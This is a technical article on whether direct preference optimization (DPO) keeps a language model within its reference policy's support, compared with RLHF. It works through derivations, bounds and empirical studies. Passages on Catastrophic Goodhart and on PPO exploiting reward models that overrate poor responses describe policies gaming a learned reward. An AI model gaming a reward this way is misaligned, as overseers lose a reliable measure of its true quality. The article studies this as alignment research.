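# Whether direct preference optimization keeps a policy within the reference policy's support, compared with RLHF

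## The shared objective, the two training methods and the meaning of support

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and it spread quickly. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

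RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, which rewards responses people like and penalizes distance from the model that training started with. The best model under this objective never produces a response that the starting model had no chance of producing. DPO derives its training loss by rearranging the objective's solution, and that loss has no separate penalty term, so training with DPO does not automatically rule out such responses.

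A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy that writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities. Training starts from the reference policy, π_ref, and is meant to keep the trained policy close to it. The reference policy is usually a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses.

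### Preferences and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data are comparisons. Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To turn comparisons into a numerical reward r(x,y), RLHF and DPO both normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers y to y' at

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

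Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance, and no finite gap makes the preference certain. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent.

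The assumption is restrictive. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps add up, so A must beat C 88% of the time. Human preferences may not follow this pattern. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the model fits if and only if the log-odds of preference sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Preferences with a consistent ranking can still violate this condition, and a larger network does not fix the problem. This source of error is separate from support, and most of the theory discussed here assumes it is absent.

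### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, the objective that both methods share is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β (τ in some papers) sets its weight. It is called "reverse" because π, the policy in training, comes first and supplies the probabilities for the average. Estimating the divergence therefore requires responses sampled from π itself. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) base their comparison of RLHF with DPO on this point in *The Importance of Online Data*. Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

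The objective has an exact solution. Write the reward as β log exp(r/β) and fold it into the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then becomes

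J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_r is the only optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to work that predates DPO.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which π_ref gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 5. A policy's support is the set of responses it gives a probability above zero, so the support of π_ref is {A, B}. With β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.6e ≈ 1.63 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 × e^5 = 0 for C. Dividing by Z ≈ 2.03 gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0. Lowering β to 0.5 raises A's probability to 0.92. Although C has the highest reward, its probability stays at zero for every β above zero and every finite reward, because the formula multiplies the probability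 that π_ref assigns.

### From the solution to the DPO loss

DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. Subtracting the reward of y' from the reward of y cancels the two copies of β log Z(x), and the probability that a judge prefers y becomes

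σ( β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π_r(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) ).

In the example, log(0.80/0.6) is about 0.29 and log(0.20/0.4) is about −0.71. Their difference is 1, the true reward gap between A and B, because log Z ≈ 0.71 cancels. For C the same expression is log(0/0), which is undefined, so no manipulation recovers C's reward of 5.

Rafailov and colleagues then replace π_r with the policy in training and fit it to the data by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is

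L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ],

with the average E taken over the preference dataset. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. It does the job that a separate reward model does in RLHF.

### Two stages against one

RLHF first trains a reward model, commonly the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the comparisons. The policy then generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise the score minus β log(π/π_ref). The penalty is therefore computed on responses from the policy as it changes during training. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) describe the drawbacks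 of this method, which are constant sampling, a second model to train and sensitive settings to tune.

DPO replaces all of this with one supervised stage on a fixed dataset. The loss uses the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair under both π and π_ref, and takes a few lines of code to implement. Developers can compute the π_ref values once, before training. In standard DPO, the model generates no responses during training.

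The DPO loss contains π and π_ref only at responses that appear in the comparisons, which has a consequence for support. The loss includes no average over the policy's own output and therefore no KL divergence, and β only multiplies the log-ratios. The loss also doesn't fix the total probability of a pair. As Wills and colleagues point out, both responses can become less likely while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

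Some authors nevertheless attribute the RLHF objective's KL penalty to the DPO loss. In *P²-DPO*, a paper on reducing hallucination in vision-language models, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO constrains the policy through a KL penalty, that this penalty becomes infinite outside the support of π_ref, and that DPO therefore cannot teach a model any response that π_ref would never generate. The first of these claims is mistaken. They also argue that the training signal for a preferred response vanishes as π_ref(y_w|x) approaches zero, because the response's implicit reward goes to infinity. This is true if π(y_w|x) stays fixed while π_ref(y_w|x) shrinks. But training normally starts with π equal to π_ref, so their ratio is 1, the implicit reward is 0 and the pair has its usual weight.

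DPO and RLHF share an optimum under certain conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that this holds even if the judges' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite reward function minimises the reward-model loss. Gopalan and colleagues stress another condition, that π can be any distribution. A real network can't meet it because it has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs. DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the network can express, with closeness weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. They construct a case with three responses in which the resulting policy earns less reward than π_ref. Support doesn't cause this failure, because π_ref is uniform and gives every response positive probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues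 (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, identify a condition that is also unrelated to support and concerns how π_ref ranks the two responses in a pair.

### Three sets that go by similar names

People who argue about whether DPO "leaves the support" or "goes out of distribution" often switch between three different sets of responses. The first is the support of π_ref, which contains every response the reference policy could produce. The second is the support of the sampling distribution μ, from which the compared responses were drawn. The third, usually the smallest, is the preference dataset, a finite list. Every response in the dataset lies in the support of μ, but neither the dataset nor the support of μ has to lie inside the support of π_ref or cover all of it.

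Four versions of the three-response example separate them. In each, the question is where response C falls.

| Set-up | C in the support of π_ref? | C in the support of μ? | C in the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref and μ both give A 0.6, B 0.4, C 0 | no | no | no |
| π_ref is uniform; μ gives A ½, B ½, C 0 | yes | no | no |
| π_ref and μ both give C 0.01; the dataset has 50 pairs | yes | yes | missing with probability 37% |
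| π_ref gives C 0; people write the responses, C among them | no | yes | yes |

The set-up with a uniform π_ref comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They use it to show why their uniqueness theorem assumes that μ and π_ref have the same support. The theorem concerns IPO, their variant of DPO with a squared-error loss. When μ never draws C, the IPO loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so infinitely many policies minimise it. In the set-up where people write C themselves, the DPO loss is undefined because it has a zero in a denominator.

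Finite data leave gaps even when μ and π_ref coincide. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also simulate a dataset of 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 possible responses. With uniform sampling, about 135 of the responses should appear in no comparison. A language model has vastly more possible responses, so any dataset omits nearly all of its support. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the DPO objective contains no explicit signal to make a good response more likely if that response is absent from the comparisons. Its probability can still change, because probabilities sum to one and a network's parameters affect many responses at once.

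How closely μ matches π_ref depends on how developers collect the data. The procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline samples both responses from π_ref, so μ equals π_ref. They also expected people to reuse public datasets, and did so themselves. The responses in their summarisation data came from a different, similarly trained model. Their dialogue data, 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, contained pairs of responses written by a language model they could not identify. For dialogue, they built π_ref by fine-tuning an open model on the preferred responses, which moves π_ref towards the data.

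Current practice is often further from the textbook case. According to Lambert, most popular preference datasets now consist of outputs from various models, judged by a strong model. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion. Strictly speaking, such a design has no single μ, because the preferred and rejected responses come from different models. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its model of the data. It also distinguishes the support of the data distribution from the support of π_ref throughout, which few papers do.

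Papers differ on which of the three sets a response must fall outside to count as "out of distribution". Song and colleagues use the term for responses outside the support of π_ref. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use it for policy-generated responses that differ from the collected data, which puts the boundary at μ. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) defines the in-distribution set most narrowly, as only the preferred and the rejected response to each prompt.

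Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) conflate two of the meanings of support in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They define out-of-distribution responses as those missing from the preference dataset. In their three-response example, a minimiser of the DPO loss puts most of its probability on the uncompared response, which also has zero probability under π_ref. In the small simulation they offer as confirmation, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. That response was already well inside the support of π_ref. The simulation therefore shows that DPO can raise the probability of a response the data did not cover, which is a weaker finding than showing that it can leave the reference policy's support.

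### The condition in the DPO theorem

Rafailov and colleagues state a requirement about support in their appendix. In the main text, they state in Theorem 1 that, "under mild assumptions", DPO loses no generality by using implicit rewards, because every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The appendix version of the theorem specifies that β must be positive and that π_ref(y|x) must be greater than zero for every prompt and every response.

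The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward function r. The result is equivalent to r because the subtracted amount is the same for all responses to a prompt, and by the inverted formula the result equals β log(π_r/π_ref). A companion proposition, under the same assumptions, shows that each class contains only one reward of this form. If there were two, their policies would differ by a factor that depends only on the prompt, and since each policy's probabilities sum to one, that factor must be 1. Reward classes and policies therefore correspond one to one, so searching over policies amounts to searching over rewards.

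If π_ref(C) is zero, the matching between rewards and optimal policies fails in both directions. A reward of 5 for C and a reward of −5 lead to the same optimal policy, so the policy no longer determines the reward. More important for DPO, a policy that gives C any probability is not optimal under RLHF's objective for any finite reward. But it is still a valid policy, so an unrestricted search for the minimum of the DPO loss includes it. The proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that the two methods have the same optima relies on every policy being optimal for some reward. With finite rewards, this is true only of policies with exactly the same support as π_ref.

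Wills and colleagues make the weaker assumption that π and π_ref are positive on the support of the comparison distribution. This is enough to make every ratio in the loss well defined. π_ref can still be zero on responses that are never compared, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain π on those responses.

The stronger condition guarantees that DPO can express every reward, up to equivalence, but not that the data identify the right one. If π_ref is uniform and μ never draws C, the theorem applies, but the loss still has infinitely many minimisers. Their reward functions fit the comparisons equally well and differ only in the reward they assign to C.

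Language models ordinarily meet the condition because their output layer gives every token some probability, but the probability of a whole response may be barely above zero. Zhang and colleagues treat responses whose probability under π_ref is below a small threshold ε as though they had zero probability. The theorem's cutoff is zero. When the probability is just above zero, the implicit reward is finite but only weakly reflects how far the policy has moved from π_ref. At Rafailov and colleagues' default of β = 0.1, making a response a million times more likely adds only about 1.4 to its implicit reward.

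## Why RLHF stays within the support, and how far it can still move

The closed-form solution multiplies the probability under π_ref, so RLHF's optimal policy, π_r, never produces a response that π_ref rules out. The objective also implies this directly. If π gives such a response a probability p above zero, the KL divergence contains the term p log(p/0), which is infinite, so J(π) is minus infinity for any finite reward. π_ref itself has a divergence of zero and earns its average reward, so it scores higher than every policy that leaves the support.

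Neither argument depends on the reward being accurate or staying below a particular limit. If a cap on length keeps the number of possible responses finite, each response only needs a finite reward. Song and colleagues suggest that their counterexample to DPO would also work against RLHF if the learned reward of an uncovered response went to infinity. The reward would have to be infinite if the response's reference probability were exactly zero, and a large finite reward is enough only if that probability is tiny but positive.

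### What survives approximate training

Any policy with a finite objective value lies inside the support, so the fact that PPO only approximates the optimum does not by itself break the guarantee. But PPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, so it can miss probability that the policy places outside the support. Suppose a policy gave a total probability of one in a million to responses outside the support. Its true KL divergence would be infinite, but 99.9% of batches of 1,000 responses would contain none of those responses, and the penalty estimated from those batches would look ordinary.

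Sampling also holds the policy back in a way that has nothing to do with the penalty. Take a policy that stores a separate score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the score of y is

π(y|x) × (r(x,y) − average reward under π).

The first factor makes the gradient vanish as the probability of y goes to zero. The effect is stronger in an actual run, because a response is rewarded only if the policy generates it. With 16 responses per prompt, 1,000 passes over the same prompt yield 16,000 responses. A response with probability 10^-9 has about a 0.0016% chance of being among them.

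Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, observed this limit in a small experiment. He trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying each problem's physical set-up. Reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a correct solution to it.

If developers drop the KL penalty, the limit from sampling remains, but the optimum may fall outside the reference policy's support. At β = 0 the objective is expected reward alone, so in the three-response example, where C has a reward of 5 and zero probability under π_ref, the best policy would always answer C. Weak or absent penalties are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program rather than a reward model checks each answer, typically to a maths or coding problem.

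*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes both practices in the training of a trillion-parameter model on maths problems. In the first stage, the developers set the penalty weight to 10^-4 and replaced the reference policy with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps. When they tried this stage without the penalty on a smaller model, the variety of the model's output collapsed and the reward crashed. They removed the penalty altogether in the second stage, which nevertheless remained stable after a change in how the loss weighted long responses. The penalty mattered here for keeping the optimisation stable rather than for keeping the model near its starting point. Resetting the reference does preserve exact zeros, because the support of each new reference lies inside that of the old one. But the allowed distance starts afresh at each reset, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

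### A bound on the divergence

Song and colleagues show how far the optimum can move while staying inside the support, assuming that the absolute value of the learned reward r̂ never exceeds a constant R'. They consider this assumption realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during online training.

The log of the density ratio at the optimum is r̂(x,y)/β − log Z(x). Averaging it under π_r gives the KL divergence:

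KL(π_r‖π_ref) = E_{π_r}[r̂]/β − log Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r̂/β) under π_ref. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so log Z(x) ≥ E_{π_ref}[r̂]/β. Substituting this in,

KL(π_r‖π_ref) ≤ (E_{π_r}[r̂] − E_{π_ref}[r̂]) / β ≤ 2R'/β.

The last step holds because two numbers between −R' and R' differ by at most 2R'. (The final line of the printed proof takes both averages under the trained policy, but the second should be under π_ref.) Song and colleagues need the bound for a theorem about RLHF's performance.

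The middle expression means that the divergence cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by β. The same bound holds for any policy with J(π) ≥ J(π_ref), because the penalty is zero at π_ref and J(π_ref) is therefore just the average reward of π_ref. So the bound holds even if PPO doesn't find the optimum, as long as the penalised objective ends no lower than it began.

### A bound on single responses

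The KL divergence is an average over responses, so limiting it still allows the probability of one response to change enormously. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with divergence ε can have a density ratio as large as about exp(ε/π(y|x)). For a divergence of 20 and a response that the new policy produces 10% of the time, the ratio can reach about e^200, or roughly 10^87.

The exact optimum obeys a much tighter limit. Its density ratio is exp(r̂(x,y)/β)/Z(x). The numerator is at most exp(R'/β). Z(x) averages terms that are all at least exp(−R'/β), so it is at least that large too. Hence

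π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(2R'/β).

This derivation uses the closed form, so it does not apply to a policy that PPO has only partly optimised. For such a policy, only the KL bound holds.

With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL bound is 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) and the density ratio can approach e^20, about 4.9 × 10^8. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 10^-9 and a reward of +1, while every other response has a reward of −1. The unnormalised weights are 10^-9 × e^10 ≈ 2.2 × 10^-5 for the rare response and e^-10 ≈ 4.5 × 10^-5 for all the others combined. After normalisation, the rare response has a probability of 0.33, and the divergence is 6.1 nats, well below the bound.

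A reward gap of 2 is not extreme either, since it corresponds to a preference of only 88%. On the strength of that preference, a response that π_ref would produce once in a billion attempts becomes a third of the optimal policy's output. The result depends sharply on β:

| β | Bound on KL, in nats | Bound on the density ratio | Final probability of the 10^-9 response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 × 10^-9 |
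| 0.2 | 10 | 2.2 × 10^4 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 2.4 × 10^17 | above 0.99999999 |

Staying within the support is therefore a weak constraint. It rules out responses with a reference probability of exactly zero but puts no useful limit on those just above it. *Ring-Zero* uses a KL weight of 10^-4 and rewards from 0 to 2. If that weight is read as applying to whole responses, the upper limit on the density ratio between the policy and the reference would be e^20,000.

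For very rare responses, sampling is the tighter constraint in practice. PPO would almost certainly never generate the 10^-9 response, so it would never reward it, and the response's probability would likely stay far below the optimal 0.33. A response with a reference probability of 10^-4, however, turns up in ordinary training, and with the same rewards and β = 0.1 its optimal probability exceeds 0.9999.

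### Rewards without a bound

If R' is huge or doesn't exist, the bound gives no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the error from doing damage.

How much a policy can raise the average reward while incurring only a small KL penalty depends on how quickly large rewards become rare among responses from π_ref. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any tolerance ε > 0 there is a policy with average reward above M and KL divergence from π_ref below ε.

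Their construction moves a small probability, c/t, onto the responses with rewards above t, which adds roughly c or more to the average reward. Suppose that rewards above t have probability t^-3 under π_ref, with t = 10^6 and c = 100. The probability of a reward above a million then rises from 10^-18 to 10^-4. The average reward rises by more than 100, and the divergence is about 10^-4 × log(10^14), or 0.003 nats. If rewards above t had probability e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 100 nats.

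Every response in this construction has positive probability under π_ref, so the failure occurs entirely within the support. The heavy tails also make the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref infinite for every β, so Z(x) cannot normalise the closed-form solution and the objective has no maximum.

Whether people would be worse off depends on where the heavy tail comes from. If true utility has a light tail and the error a heavy one, some policies have an enormous learned reward but almost no divergence from π_ref and no more utility than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also show that the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β falls towards zero if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit.

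Their tests of two openly available reward models found little sign of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses generated by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores looked clearly light-tailed on the Llama responses but were ambiguous on the random tokens. They then searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward, which is far less reward for the divergence than the theorem describes. The search covered a minute part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out others that Starling overrates more.

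A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded. The theorem is relevant to such a model only if its rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues also note that the low-divergence policies are one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not lead to them. They think reward and divergence would more likely both grow.

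Light tails do not guarantee safety, because the positive result assumes that error and utility are independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only among responses of middling utility. Selecting hard for a high learned reward then favours those middling responses, and expected utility returns to its starting value. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell as optimisation continued, even though the reward models they tested seem light-tailed. Clipping the reward removes the heavy-tail problem, but it also ignores real differences when the thing being rewarded is itself heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

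### Whether trained models leave the practical support

An ordinary language model gives every response some probability, so experiments cannot show it leaving the exact support. Researchers instead test whether reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model solve problems that its starting model would practically never solve. Nearly all of this work uses RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a checker makes successes easy to count. Researchers usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Yue and colleagues started the current debate in 2025. According to Yang's summary, they found that the starting model overtakes the RL-trained one once k reaches the hundreds.

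*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight trained models with their starting models question by question. It counts a question as within a model's empirical support if at least one sampled answer passes the check, using 256 to 16,384 samples per question. One of the trained models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, could still solve 2,388 of the questions its starting model could solve, but it lost 175 others and gained 48 new ones. All eight models lost more questions than they gained.

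These losses came with large improvements on the first attempt. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the same ProRL model did better with few attempts but levelled off at 30%, while its starting model reached 40% with 1,024 attempts.

The losses cannot come from the KL-penalised objective, as a derivation in the appendix of the same paper makes clear. Let c be the total probability that π_ref gives to correct answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum raises that total to

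e^(1/β) c / (1 − c + e^(1/β) c),

which is never below c. It multiplies every correct answer by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. Real training must therefore depart from the exact optimum when it loses questions. Finite samples and parameters shared across questions are plausible reasons, but Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes and did not isolate a cause.

The gains are also weak evidence of departures from the practical support. If a starting model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about one in 2,700, which is far above the 10^-9 in the worked example. Some gains may reflect better formatting, since ProRL had trained on one of the test collections and its starting model often wrote answers in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues corrected for the formatting errors they noticed.

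Yang found similarly little expansion in 20 released models. He took the RL model's score on problems that its starting model had finished but answered wrongly in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's score on problems that the RL model had finished but answered wrongly in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% held up when he resampled the answers or read them.

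The strongest contrary evidence comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, which let them check every step it took. They then applied RL, rewarding only the correct final symbol. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. During RL, the model first became more reliable at applying single rules, then began to combine several rules into one valid step, which it had never seen in its earlier training.

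A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logic circuits. Across four difficulty levels of 40 problems each, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. In both experiments, the problems were hard because the length limit was too short for a step-by-step solution, so the model improved by learning valid shortcuts. This is a new ability, but a narrower one than solving unfamiliar kinds of problems.

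This result is compatible with a limit from sampling if the limit applies to steps rather than whole responses. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, each with probability 0.1. The full solution then has probability 10^-10, so in practice the model will never sample it. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 0.9, the solution's probability rises to about 0.35 before the model has ever been rewarded for it. The skills the starting model already has therefore matter a great deal. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the shortcuts did not reliably appear when earlier training had shown the rules mostly in isolation rather than in chains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen only forward or only backward reasoning during fine-tuning made essentially no progress under RL on the type of problem that suited the other strategy, while a model that had seen both learned to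 choose between them.

Other recent results are mixed, and the number of samples limits what they can establish. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used fewer distinct solution strategies after RL, but some of them did not appear in the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths problems, and that the outcome depends on the order of the training stages. In *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising.

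Supervised training is not limited by what the model samples, because the correct answers come from outside the model. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, an RL algorithm. On one university-level benchmark, with 256 samples per question, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34.

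### How much carries over to RLHF

These limits also apply to RLHF because, as in RLVR, the model generates its own training responses, so a response it never samples earns no reward. The counts of gained and lost questions do not carry over to RLHF, because it has no checker and most of its prompts have many acceptable answers.

RLHF and RLVR also use different rewards. A right-or-wrong reward leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged at the optimum, whereas a learned reward can make one acceptable answer much more likely than another. If the reward model overrates some responses, the policy will shift towards them. Hard RLVR problems give no useful signal until the first success, but a reward model scores every response from the first batch. An RLHF policy can therefore move in small steps, each towards responses it can already sample, and end up favouring responses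 that π_ref would hardly ever have produced. RLVR experiments are thus a poor guide to how far RLHF can drift, and they probably understate it.

Standard DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, has neither the KL penalty nor the limit from sampling.

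## A policy outside the support that minimises the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the missing penalty with one prompt and three possible responses, y1, y2 and y3. The reference policy gives y1 and y2 a probability of 0.5 each and never produces y3. The preference dataset contains a single comparison, in which y1 was preferred to y2.

Let a and b be the probabilities that π gives to y1 and y2, which leaves 1 − a − b for y3. The DPO loss is then

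−log σ(β log(a/0.5) − β log(b/0.5)) = log(1 + (b/a)^β).

The reference probabilities cancel because they are equal, and the probability of y3 does not appear in the loss. The loss cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive. A policy with probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the DPO loss even though 90% of its answers come from outside the reference policy's support, whereas RLHF gives (1, 0, 0).

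With β = 0.1, some policies compare as follows:

| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | DPO loss | KL from π_ref, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Nearly always y1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| DPO minimiser chosen by Xu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | infinite |
| A more extreme DPO minimiser | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | infinite |

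The policy that nearly always answers y1 stays inside the support and gives the preferred response 99% of the time. Its loss is still well above that of the last policy, which gives the preferred response once in a thousand answers. Only the ratio of b to a counts. (At β = 1 the difference in loss would shrink to 0.01, but the ordering would be the same.)

The RLHF solution also has a loss of zero, so DPO could return it, but the loss does not favour it over the policies below it in the table.

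### The two halves of the theorem

The example completes the proof of Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, which compares two sets of policies. The first set contains every policy that RLHF can produce by fitting a reward model to the dataset and then maximising J exactly. The second contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. The theorem states that the first set is a proper subset of the second, so every RLHF solution minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not RLHF solutions.

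To prove the inclusion, let π_r be the optimal policy for any reward function r. The implicit reward of π_r differs from r only by β log Z(x), which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the reward-model loss of r. Every policy also has an implicit reward whose reward-model loss equals the policy's DPO loss, so no policy can have a DPO loss below the minimum reward-model loss. The optimal policy for a best-fitting reward attains this minimum and therefore minimises the DPO loss.

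PPO sometimes exploits a reward model that overrates poor responses. Xu and colleagues point out that, by this half of the theorem, any policy PPO finds in this way is also a solution for DPO, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the bad solutions. Like the equivalence of the two optima, this result holds only if a policy can be any distribution.

The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss but assigns probability outside the support of π_ref, so RLHF could not produce it with any finite reward. Therefore, not every policy that minimises the DPO loss is an RLHF solution.

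The three-response example proves only that the DPO set is sometimes larger than the RLHF set. Xu and colleagues state the theorem too strongly, as though the DPO set were larger for every dataset. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, give two conditions under which the DPO loss has exactly one minimiser. The reference policy must give every response a positive probability, and a chain of wins must lead from any response to any other. The three-response example meets neither condition. When both hold, the best-fitting reward is unique up to a constant, and its RLHF solution is the policy that minimises the DPO loss, so the two sets coincide.

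The theorem also concerns only which policies minimise the loss, so it does not imply that DPO training would move from (0.5, 0.5, 0) towards (0.1, 0, 0.9) rather than towards (1, 0, 0).

### A minimum that no finite reward reaches

The proof begins with the set of reward models that minimise the reward-model loss, which is empty in this example. If d is the fitted reward gap between y1 and y2, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)). The loss is 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10, and it keeps falling as d grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Under a literal reading, which allows only finite rewards, the RLHF set is also empty, and the theorem holds trivially in this case.

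The DPO loss can reach its minimum because a policy can give y2 a probability of exactly zero, provided that log 0 counts as minus infinity. The DPO policy in the example is therefore a true minimiser. The RLHF policy (1, 0, 0) is only a limit, because with a finite gap d, RLHF gives y1 a probability of σ(d/β), which is always below 1. For d = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 0.99995.

Allowing infinite rewards would make the set non-empty, but if y2 can have a reward of minus infinity, y3 might have a reward of plus infinity. The closed-form solution would then multiply an infinite weight by y3's reference probability of zero. That product is undefined, so the formula would no longer exclude y3 from the policy's support.

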